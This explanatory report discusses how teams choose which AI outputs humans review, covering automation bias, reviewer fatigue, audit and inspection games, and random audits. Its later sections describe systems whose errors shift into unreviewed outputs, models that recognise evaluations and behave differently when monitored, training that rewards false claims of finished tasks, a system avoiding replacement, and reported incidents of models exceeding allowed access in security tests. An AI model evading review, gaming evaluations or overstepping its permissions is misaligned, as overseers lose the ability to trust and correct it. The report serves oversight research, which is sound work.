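In both experiments, people could form their own view before seeing the AI's, but someone reviewing a finished output usually can't. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. A team could have the expert answer first and then compare the two answers when the judgment is short and important, such as whether a contract allows early termination. Doing this for a long report or a large program would mean producing it twice.

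Experts seem less prone to automation bias when the task is familiar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. In the studies that did find bias among experts doing their usual work, the evidence was much weaker.

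The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Reviewers will probably reject fewer outputs if they can approve one with a click but have to fill in a form to reject it.

A system can abstain from answering when it is unsure, but this helps only partly. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) looked at cases where an AI's prediction was wrong. Clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without the AI, 50% with it, and 55% when it could abstain. Abstaining reduced needless treatment, but more patients who should have been treated were not.

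Better AI can also make people less careful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around letters. As the boxes became more accurate, people made fewer mistakes overall but accepted more of the wrong boxes. A team that upgrades its AI system should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate again.

### How developers oversee agents

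For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, sometimes watched the agent work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, perhaps because they usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer said that an agent rarely recovers when redirected partway through a task, so it is better to stop it and start again.

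The agent's code was hard to review because the developers had not written it. They also had to reread it after every fix, since the agent might have changed something else. Many took shortcuts: they checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, relied on passing tests, or skimmed the changes for anything odd.

These shortcuts are sensible, but each depends on something the developer may not have checked. Passing tests are good evidence only if the tests cover what matters, and agents sometimes write the tests themselves. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed, but models often make the same errors.

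Developers placed the most trust in AI output in the areas they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit". A record of this review would show that every line was checked, but not whether the developer could have recognised a mistake.

Some developers already put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same company, and all were experienced users, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

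### Why careful review costs more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that employers have to pay more to motivate careful review when the AI is reliable. An employer can't easily see how much effort a reviewer makes, and when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything looks almost as accurate as a careful one.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, express the argument mathematically. Let p be the AI's error rate, e the reviewer's effort and q(e) the chance of catching an error at that effort. If the employer pays R for each correct final output, the reviewer's expected gain is

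R × [1 − p + p × q(e)] − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. More effort raises the expected pay only when the AI has made an error, so the benefit is proportional to p. The reviewer stops adding effort when the extra pay equals the extra cost:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Halving p therefore doubles the payment needed for the same effort. In one simple version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so R = e/p. To get reviewers to catch 80% of errors, the employer would have to pay:

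| AI error rate | Payment per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 in the same units. Random spot checks don't solve the problem if they only check whether the final output is correct, because at an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads nothing passes 99% of them. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated accuracy-based payments also have to grow without limit as p approaches zero, though they may grow more slowly.

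They propose planting outputs with known errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of outputs are planted errors, a bonus of 16 for each one caught produces the same 80% effort and costs an average of 0.64 per output, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will check only the items that seem artificial. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes is a good way to do this.

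The argument assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and effort, and that the employer can't fine them. A doctor or lawyer who could lose their licence has other reasons to be careful. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, summarises the professors' view that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. The experiments by Yin and colleagues don't settle whether they are right, because the simulated reviewers follow the assumed formula.

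The magazine also reports that companies may respond by limiting their use of AI, accepting its occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable, so that people know when to check. A good selection rule also makes reviewers' effort more worthwhile, because it raises the error rate among the outputs they see.

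### Simulations of tired reviewers

So far, this report has assumed that the number of reviews does not affect their quality. Turan simulates what happens if it does, using the same 125 actions and scoring program. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches some capacity. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan chose this curve without fitting it to data on people.

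| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse because safe actions tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The high percentages reflect a difficult set of actions and a weak scoring program. Turan claims only that the best share of actions to review can be below 100%.

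That result also depends on the order of review. If the team could rank all 125 actions by risk and show the riskiest first, the extra reviews would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before the riskier actions. Under Turan's curve, the reviewer would still catch at least 20% of the dangerous actions among the extra ones, so reviewing everything would be best if review time didn't matter. A limit on the number of reviews therefore matters most for an agent's actions, which arrive one at a time and can't be delayed.

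Turan's simulation builds on FALCON, a method from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). FALCON decides whether a person or an AI should classify each image, taking into account how many the person has already done. In its fatigue curve, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and later declines. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% after five images. It is still close to 95% after 50, but falls to about 73% after 100 and 50% after 150. On one of the data sets, the AI was right about 65% of the time, so with this curve the AI would be the better choice for an average image once the person had classified about 108.

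FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four image data sets, whatever share of the work the AI did. But the people were simulated, and their mistakes didn't depend on how difficult the image was. The experiment shows that a program can adapt to this kind of fatigue, but not that real reviewers tire this way.

There is less evidence from human reviewers. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with fatigue, though people may also have learned to expect safe commands. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical, but one case isn't enough to establish that the workload was the cause. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. That looks too optimistic, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

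### Limiting and routing the work

A team can measure how fatigue affects its own reviewers by planting known errors at different points in a session. If the true detection rates were 17% early and 5% late, about 100 planted errors at each stage would usually be enough to show the difference. The team has to stop planted errors from reaching customers or running as commands, even when a reviewer approves them, and exclude them when it estimates the system's error rate.

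The break-even rule then sets a limit on a reviewer's workload. In the earlier queue, a disputed output had a 20% chance of being wrong, an error cost 2 and a review cost 0.1. Reviewing it is worthwhile as long as the reviewer's detection rate is above 0.1 / (0.2 × 2) = 25%. The workload limit should be lower when outputs arrive in a stream, because each review also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They also want interfaces that slow people down at important decisions, though delaying every decision equally would help little.

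Teams can also get more from the same hours by matching outputs to reviewers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present DeCCaF, a method that predicts how likely each expert is to be wrong about each case. It then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors, within the number each expert can take. It needs only one expert's verdict on each past case, which is what most organisations have. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%.

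The best assignment may give an output to someone other than the person who is best at reviewing it. Suppose that Ana catches 95% of errors in contracts and 90% in code, Ben catches 90% in contracts and 50% in code, and each can review one batch. Ana is better at both, but she should take the code, because they would then catch 90% of the errors in each batch. If Ana took the contracts instead, Ben would miss half of the errors in the code.

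All of this uses up some of the review budget, but the share can be small. If a team with 200 reviews makes 10 of them planted errors, it has 190 left for real outputs. If reviewers normally catch half of the errors they see, the team will still catch about as many real errors as before if the planted ones raise that rate to 53%. Second reviews can take up much more of the budget. Checking every output twice halves the number of outputs the team can review, so it makes sense to reserve second reviews for cases where another verdict could change the decision.

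## What if the system under review adapts to the selection rule?

When a system adapts to a selection rule, its errors become rarer among the outputs reviewers read and stay common among the rest. This can happen without any intent to avoid review, because ordinary training favours outputs that nobody corrects. Reviewing some outputs at random limits the problem, since a system can't influence a random draw. It is much less certain that random review can deter an AI system the way audits are supposed to deter people.

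### Adaptation without intent

In this invented example, a system makes two kinds of error, A and B, each in 5% of its outputs. The selection rule sends reviewers half of the outputs with error A but only 1% of those with error B. Reviewers notice 80% of the errors in the outputs they receive, so they correct 40% of all A errors and 0.8% of all B errors. The developer trains each new version on the corrections. For simplicity, suppose each round reduces the rate of each error by the share that reviewers corrected.

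| | At the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with error A | 5% | 1.1% |
| Outputs with error B | 5% | 4.9% |
| Outputs with either error | 10% | 6.0% |
| Outputs in which reviewers find an error | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Share of all errors that reviewers find | 20% | 8% |

The system makes 40% fewer errors, but reviewers find 77% fewer, so a team that judged the system by what reviewers find would think it had improved about twice as much as it had. The selection rule also now selects a much smaller share of the remaining errors for review.

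The system doesn't need to know that a selection rule exists for this to happen. If the developer also treated every unreviewed output as correct, training would reinforce the B errors instead of leaving them alone. A developer could get a similar result without training on corrections, by comparing several versions of a system and releasing the one that triggers the fewest alerts.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they measure whether a model behaves as intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights how much Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may improve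 more than the behaviour does, and monitoring it becomes less informative.

A strategic system uses information about the selection rule to choose outputs for their effect on the chance of review. It would behave differently when it had evidence that a review was likely, whereas the system in the example makes B errors equally often whether or not anyone is checking.

The difference affects which remedies will work. Adding randomly chosen outputs to the training data would reduce the B errors in the example, because reviewers would start to correct them. A strategic system, though, might respond to a new selection rule as soon as it learned of the change. But a team can rarely tell the two cases apart from the errors alone, because in both, errors are concentrated in the outputs that reviewers don't read, so it makes sense to choose a selection rule that works reasonably well in either case.

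### Who controls the signals?

Selection rules differ in how much the system under review can affect the signals they use:

| Signal | The system's control over it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Almost complete | The system writes the number itself |
| Token probabilities | Indirect | They come from the system's own parameters, which training changes |
| Disagreement with other models | Partial | The system controls only its own answer |
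| A separate checker's score | Partial | The system writes the text that the checker reads, but doesn't control the checker |
| Type of action | Very little | Other software records whether a command deletes files or sends money |
| Random draw | None | The draw doesn't depend on the output |

A system can undermine a selection rule without anyone intending it. Post-training makes language models more overconfident, though no developer wants that, and a rule that relies on stated confidence then works less well. A separate checker is safer, but less so if the developer uses its scores as a training reward, because training then favours outputs the checker scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A team that wants to keep a checker useful for selection should avoid training the system on that checker's scores.

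This is another reason to consider the stakes as well as the probability of error. In the queue of 10,000 outputs from the section on stakes, checking the 50 high-stakes outputs accounted for about three quarters of the loss avoided by the best plan for 200 reviews. If the team defines that group by permissions, this part of the benefit doesn't depend on estimating whether an output looks suspicious. But permissions can't help the team choose among the 8,000 routine outputs, which all have the same low stakes.

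Keeping the rule secret is weaker protection than it may seem. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of attacks on machine learning systems, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) assume that an attacker may know everything about a classifier, because secrecy is unreliable. They think an attacker is less likely to also know every detail of a separate program that watches for attacks. But when an AI system learns from reviewers' corrections, those corrections also give it information about which outputs people read. The team would do better to pick a rule that still works after the system has learned it.

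### Crafted items in active learning

A small experiment in active learning shows what can happen when someone exploits a predictable selection rule. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten fives from sixes. It started with five labelled images of each digit and requested more labels one at a time. Before each request, an attacker who knew the current classifier added one artificial image to the pool. Among the images exactly on the classifier's boundary between the two digits, the attacker chose the one whose label would teach the classifier least.

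Uncertainty sampling always selects the item closest to the boundary, so it used every request on the attacker's images. Miller and colleagues compared it with random selection and with a rule that picks the item expected to improve the classifier most. They also tried mixed rules, which used expected improvement for 25%, 50% or 75% of the requests and uncertainty for the rest.

| Selection rule | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
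|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Best | Worst |
| Random | Poor | Fairly good |
| Expected improvement | Fast at first, then stuck at a worse classifier | Fast at first, then stuck at a worse classifier |
| Mixed | Good, whatever the mixture | Good, and better with more expected improvement |

Random selection resisted the attack but made less use of each label. The rule based on expected improvement got stuck because it selected too many examples of one digit. Mixing it with uncertainty sampling corrected this imbalance. With the 75% mixture, the classifier's error fell quickly and steadily even under attack.

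All the labels in the experiment were correct, so the damage came entirely from labeling unhelpful items. The attack had less effect on a simpler data set with only two measurements per item, where it made the classifier worse for about the first 15 requests before the classifier recovered. The attacker had unusually complete knowledge, and the classifiers were far simpler than a language model, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in AI oversight.

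Any rule that selects items by one predictable signal has this weakness, because whoever supplies the items can influence how the review budget is spent. In AI oversight, the system under review supplies all of them. Suppose an update makes a system report low confidence in thousands of good outputs. A rule based only on stated confidence would spend the whole budget on those. Limiting the share of the budget allocated by any one signal would leave some reviews for other outputs.

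### The inspection game

So far, the system has responded to the selection rule but not to the consequences of getting caught. Game theorists study those consequences with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check and the other party decides whether to break a rule.

Let G be what a violator gains if nobody detects the violation, and let P be the penalty if somebody does. As before, π is the inclusion probability, here the chance that a reviewer checks the item, and d is the reviewer's detection rate. The chance of getting caught is π × d, and a violator who gets caught also loses the gain. The expected payoff from a violation is therefore

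(1 − πd) × G − πd × P

If obeying the rule pays zero, the violation isn't worthwhile when this is zero or less, which means that

π ≥ G / (d × (G + P))

With G = 1, P = 9 and d = 0.8, the inspector has to check at least 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 12.5% of items. The table gives the lowest review probability that deters a violation, for different penalties and detection rates:

| Penalty | Reviewers detect 80% | Reviewers detect 50% | Reviewers detect 13.6% |
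|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 62.5% | 100% | Impossible |
| 9 times the gain | 12.5% | 20% | 74% |
| 49 times the gain | 2.5% | 4% | 15% |

The last column uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test of approval prompts. When the penalty equals the gain, reviewers that unreliable can't deter violations even if they check everything. At the 5% rate testers reached late in a session, a penalty of nine times the gain would also be too small.

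The team with 10,000 outputs can review only 2% of them. If it chose that 2% at random and reviewers detected 80% of violations, the penalty would have to be about 62 times the gain. Raising the review probability to 12.5% for the routine outputs alone would take 1,000 reviews, five times the team's budget.

Selective review deters violations mainly in the same groups where it detects them. The best plan for the queue checks all the high-stakes outputs and a third of the disputed ones. With a penalty of nine times the gain, both groups are well above the 12.5% threshold, but the routine and uncertain groups are below it because they get no reviews. That may be acceptable if a violation in a routine output can't do much harm.

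### Audit games with known rules

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends the inspection game to many targets, using the example of a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each access and the size of the punishment, and an employee who knows both decides whether to commit a violation and which one. The researchers assume that the employee knows the rule because the audit should work even if people learn how it operates.

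In this model, punishment also harms the organization that imposes it. Blocki and colleagues give the example of heavy fines that make hospital staff fearful and less productive. The hospital therefore can't simply replace audits with enormous fines, although doing so would make sense under the inspection formula alone.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, reach a different conclusion about penalties. They study people who may misreport their circumstances to obtain a benefit, such as applicants to a US welfare programme that limits recipients' assets. In their model, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the agency worse off. But the model assumes that punishing costs nothing and that auditors never penalise an honest person. If reviewers wrongly penalise 5% of correct outputs, the expected reward for honest behaviour also falls, and the 12.5%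 threshold rises to about 13.2%. That increase is small, but each false accusation does more harm as the penalty grows.

The model of Das and colleagues is more useful for deciding which claims to audit. Suppose a truthful claim pays $100, a false claim pays either $300 or $600, and the penalty for a false claim caught in an audit is $1,000. A false $300 claim is not worth making if the agency audits at least 20% of $300 claims, since (300 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.2. For $600 claims, the agency needs to audit at least 50%. By the same logic, reviewers should check a kind of output more often when errors in it bring the system a larger reward, even if errors look equally likely in other kinds.

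The share of cases that must be audited to deter cheating varies widely with real penalties. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. If the full fee applies and inspectors never miss a case, checking about 5% of drivers could deter people from evading a $5 toll. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so deterrence would require checking 10% to 20% of exports.

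### When alerts exceed the budget

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers a problem closer to AI oversight. On a typical workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff accessed electronic medical records about 1.8 million times, and software raised more than 30,000 alerts. Privacy officials could investigate only a small fraction of them. If officials prioritize categories of alert by potential harm, the lowest categories may get no checks at all, and a would-be violator can take that into account.

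Their solution chooses the order of the categories at random, with probabilities that a program calculates, and limits how much of the budget each category can use. In the following invented example, officials can investigate 100 alerts a day in three categories:

| Policy | Category A, 60 alerts | Category B, 60 alerts | Category C, 200 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, then B, then C | 100% | 67% | 0% |
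| Reverse the order on half of the days, chosen at random | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| The same, with at most 40 checks per category | 50% | 67% | 15% |

The percentages are the average chance that officials investigate an alert. Either random policy gives every category some protection, but officials check category A less often. The best probabilities depend on how much a violator would gain in each category and how severe the penalty would be. The method did significantly better than approaches that ignored how violators would respond, both on six weeks of hospital logs and on 1,000 credit card applications.

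*Audit Games* assumes that the violator knows exactly which items the auditor will have to choose from. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that this doesn't fit alerts very well, because nobody can predict how many false alerts there will be on a given day. The 2019 paper also found that fixing the order and the limits before seeing the day's alerts can lead to significantly higher losses.

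Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims gives no advantage. The two results are compatible because they assume so many applicants that the mix of claims is entirely predictable once the policy is known, so seeing the claims adds little. A team reviewing AI outputs is more likely to face an unpredictable mix, so it should probably adjust its plan each day while always keeping some chance of review for every category.

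A high chance of review means little if the reviewer can't judge the item. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine certain targets. Selecting AI outputs at random provides hardly any protection against errors in contracts if only programmers are available to read the contracts.

### What would a penalty mean for an AI system?

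An employee can foresee that losing a job or paying a fine would leave them worse off. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI system, but there are at least three possibilities.

One possible penalty is a low reward during training, and the inspection formula then applies even if the system has no intentions. Suppose that falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task brings an extra reward of G when nobody notices and a penalty of P when a reviewer does. If π is the chance that the output is reviewed and d is the chance that the reviewer detects the false claim, the average reward for making it is (1 − πd)G − πdP, compared with zero for admitting failure. Reinforcement learning will tend to make false claims more common if this average is positive and less common if it is negative. A training programme that reviews too few outputs, with penalties that are too small,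 could therefore teach the system to make false claims.

Large penalties don't fully make up for rare reviews in training, because the system has to produce the penalised output often enough to learn from it. With a 2% chance of review and an 80% detection rate, there is a 72% chance that 20 false claims in a row all go unpenalised. A training run on only those 20 would reward every one, however large the penalty was. Training can also lower the detection rate, d, by making the remaining false claims more convincing, so the team has to keep measuring d.

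A second kind of penalty comes after release, when an organisation might withdraw the system's permissions, restore an earlier version or switch to a competitor. Such penalties can deter the system only if it represents those consequences and chooses its outputs partly to avoid them. Developers don't know how far current systems do either. Such deterrence would also be an odd goal, because a system that works hard to avoid being replaced may be more dangerous than one that is indifferent to replacement.

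The third possibility is to penalise the company that develops the system. A customer can negotiate a contract that requires refunds when errors exceed an agreed rate, and companies respond to lost revenue. But the company chooses how to train the system, not what to write in each output, so the penalty works best when the customer can measure the error rate reliably. If the customer measures only the errors that a known selection rule finds, the company benefits from reducing those errors and leaving the others.

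Random review is useful even if these penalties deter nothing. When reviewers check 2% of outputs at random and detect 80% of the violations in them, they catch about one violation in 62. If the system commits 100 violations, they have an 80% chance of catching at least one. Many copies of the same AI system may be working at once, and a violation by one copy is evidence about all of them, whereas auditing one taxpayer reveals little about the next. A single confirmed violation can therefore justify restricting every copy or searching past outputs for similar violations.

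### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has combined random and selective review for many years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate programmes. One audits tax returns that seem likely to understate what the taxpayer owes. The other draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within categories of income and tax credits, and checks them almost line by line.

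The random audits help the agency estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which it put at $441 billion, and identify new kinds of non-compliance. The agency also uses them to train one of the main models that select returns for the other programme. It doesn't train that model on the audits the model selects, so that the model doesn't keep learning only about the kinds of return it already selects. An AI team could train a checker on its random share of reviewed outputs for the same reason.

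Random audits on this scale can hardly deter people by themselves. Americans file well over 100 million individual returns a year, so fewer than one in 6,000 gets a random audit. Even if auditors caught every false return they examined, to deter cheating, the penalty would have to be about 6,000 times the gain. Any deterrence must come mainly from selective audits, other checks, and taxpayers' uncertainty about whom the agency will audit. Henderson and colleagues say the evidence on whether audits deter people is mixed, and note that deterrence requires some randomness in the selection.

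One study used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether a single audit programme could both raise revenue and estimate total unpaid tax. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of total unpaid tax. Auditing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. The study also introduced a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. This method raised about as much revenue as the alternatives and removed the bias, though its estimates varied more from one sample to the next.

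The test can't show how taxpayers would have adapted, because they filed these returns before the new selection methods existed. Experiments that replay old AI outputs through a new selection rule have the same limitation.

The objection critics raise to random tax audits, that they burden people who have done nothing wrong, applies much less to random checks of AI outputs. Checking a correct output takes reviewers' time and may cause a short delay. The main drawback is that reviewers miss errors they would have caught by checking other outputs instead.

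### Random reviews in the queue of 10,000

The queue makes it possible to put a figure on that cost. The best plan spends no reviews on routine outputs, so if the system adapts, or simply changes, and their error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the team has no way to notice. The next table shows what happens if the team moves some reviews from disputed outputs to randomly chosen routine ones:

| Reviews moved | Reduction in avoided loss | Chance of finding an error at the old rate of 0.5% | Chance of finding an error at the new rate of 5% |
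|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 3% | 8% | 56% |
| 50 | 8% | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 15% | 33% | 98% |

Each review moved gives up 0.32 in avoided loss and gains 0.004, so moving 20 reduces the avoided loss by 20 × 0.316 = 6.3, or 3% of the 208 that the best plan avoids. At the new error rate, each routine review has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of finding an error, so 20 reviews have a 1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56% chance of finding at least one.

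One error is weak evidence that anything has changed, especially with 100 reviews, where a team would find at least one error a third of the time at the old rate. A team that makes 100 routine reviews could wait for two errors before it investigates. It would find at least two 91% of the time at the new rate and 6% of the time at the old one. With 20 reviews, it makes more sense to respond to a single error by checking more routine outputs in the next period.

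These losses look small next to the loss that random reviews could expose. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, there would be 360 more errors in each period. At a loss of 1 per error, that is more than the total loss that all 200 reviews avoid under the best plan.

How large the random share should be depends on how often such changes happen. Suppose the team fixes the fault at the end of the period in which it first finds an error. With 20 routine reviews, finding one takes an average of 1.8 periods, and with 100 it takes about one. The larger share reduces losses by roughly 280 each time the error rate rises, but increases them by 25 in every period, so it is worthwhile if the rate rises more often than about once in 11 periods. A team that has just installed a new version of its AI system might therefore start with a large random share and reduce it later.

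The outputs for review should be drawn after the system has finished them, so that their content cannot depend on which ones are drawn. If the low-prevalence effect cut reviewers' detection rate for routine outputs from 80% to 40%, the chance of finding at least one error in 20 reviews would fall from 56% to 33%.

Random review is far less useful for finding isolated incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had used an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of the models' activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material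 for an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Finding such rare events requires a broad automated search, although that search can also have gaps. The gap in the earlier search apparently had nothing to do with adaptation, but it had the same effect as giving a group of outputs no chance of review.

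### Do current AI systems adapt?

There is good evidence that AI models can recognise some tests and change their behaviour. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The study draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to examine how oversight could become harder. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and describes the recognition of tests as a pressure that is already visible. It also says that existing methods largely work well for today's systems.

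AISI then tested new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that this work also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes one set of tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

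Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind may not settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test that the model recognises.

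Randomly reviewing ordinary work avoids part of the problem, because the outputs are real and nobody has to stage a convincing scenario. But a system that treats most tasks as possible tests might still behave differently on the few that it doesn't, and a small random sample could easily miss those.

None of these results concerns a system that learned a particular team's selection rule and changed its outputs in response. They suggest that some models have the abilities needed to adapt strategically, but they don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. A system can adapt through training without these abilities, so a team should expect such adaptation whenever a developer trains the system on reviewers' corrections.

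Developers are uncertain how much they are missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, that reason will weaken as the models improve.
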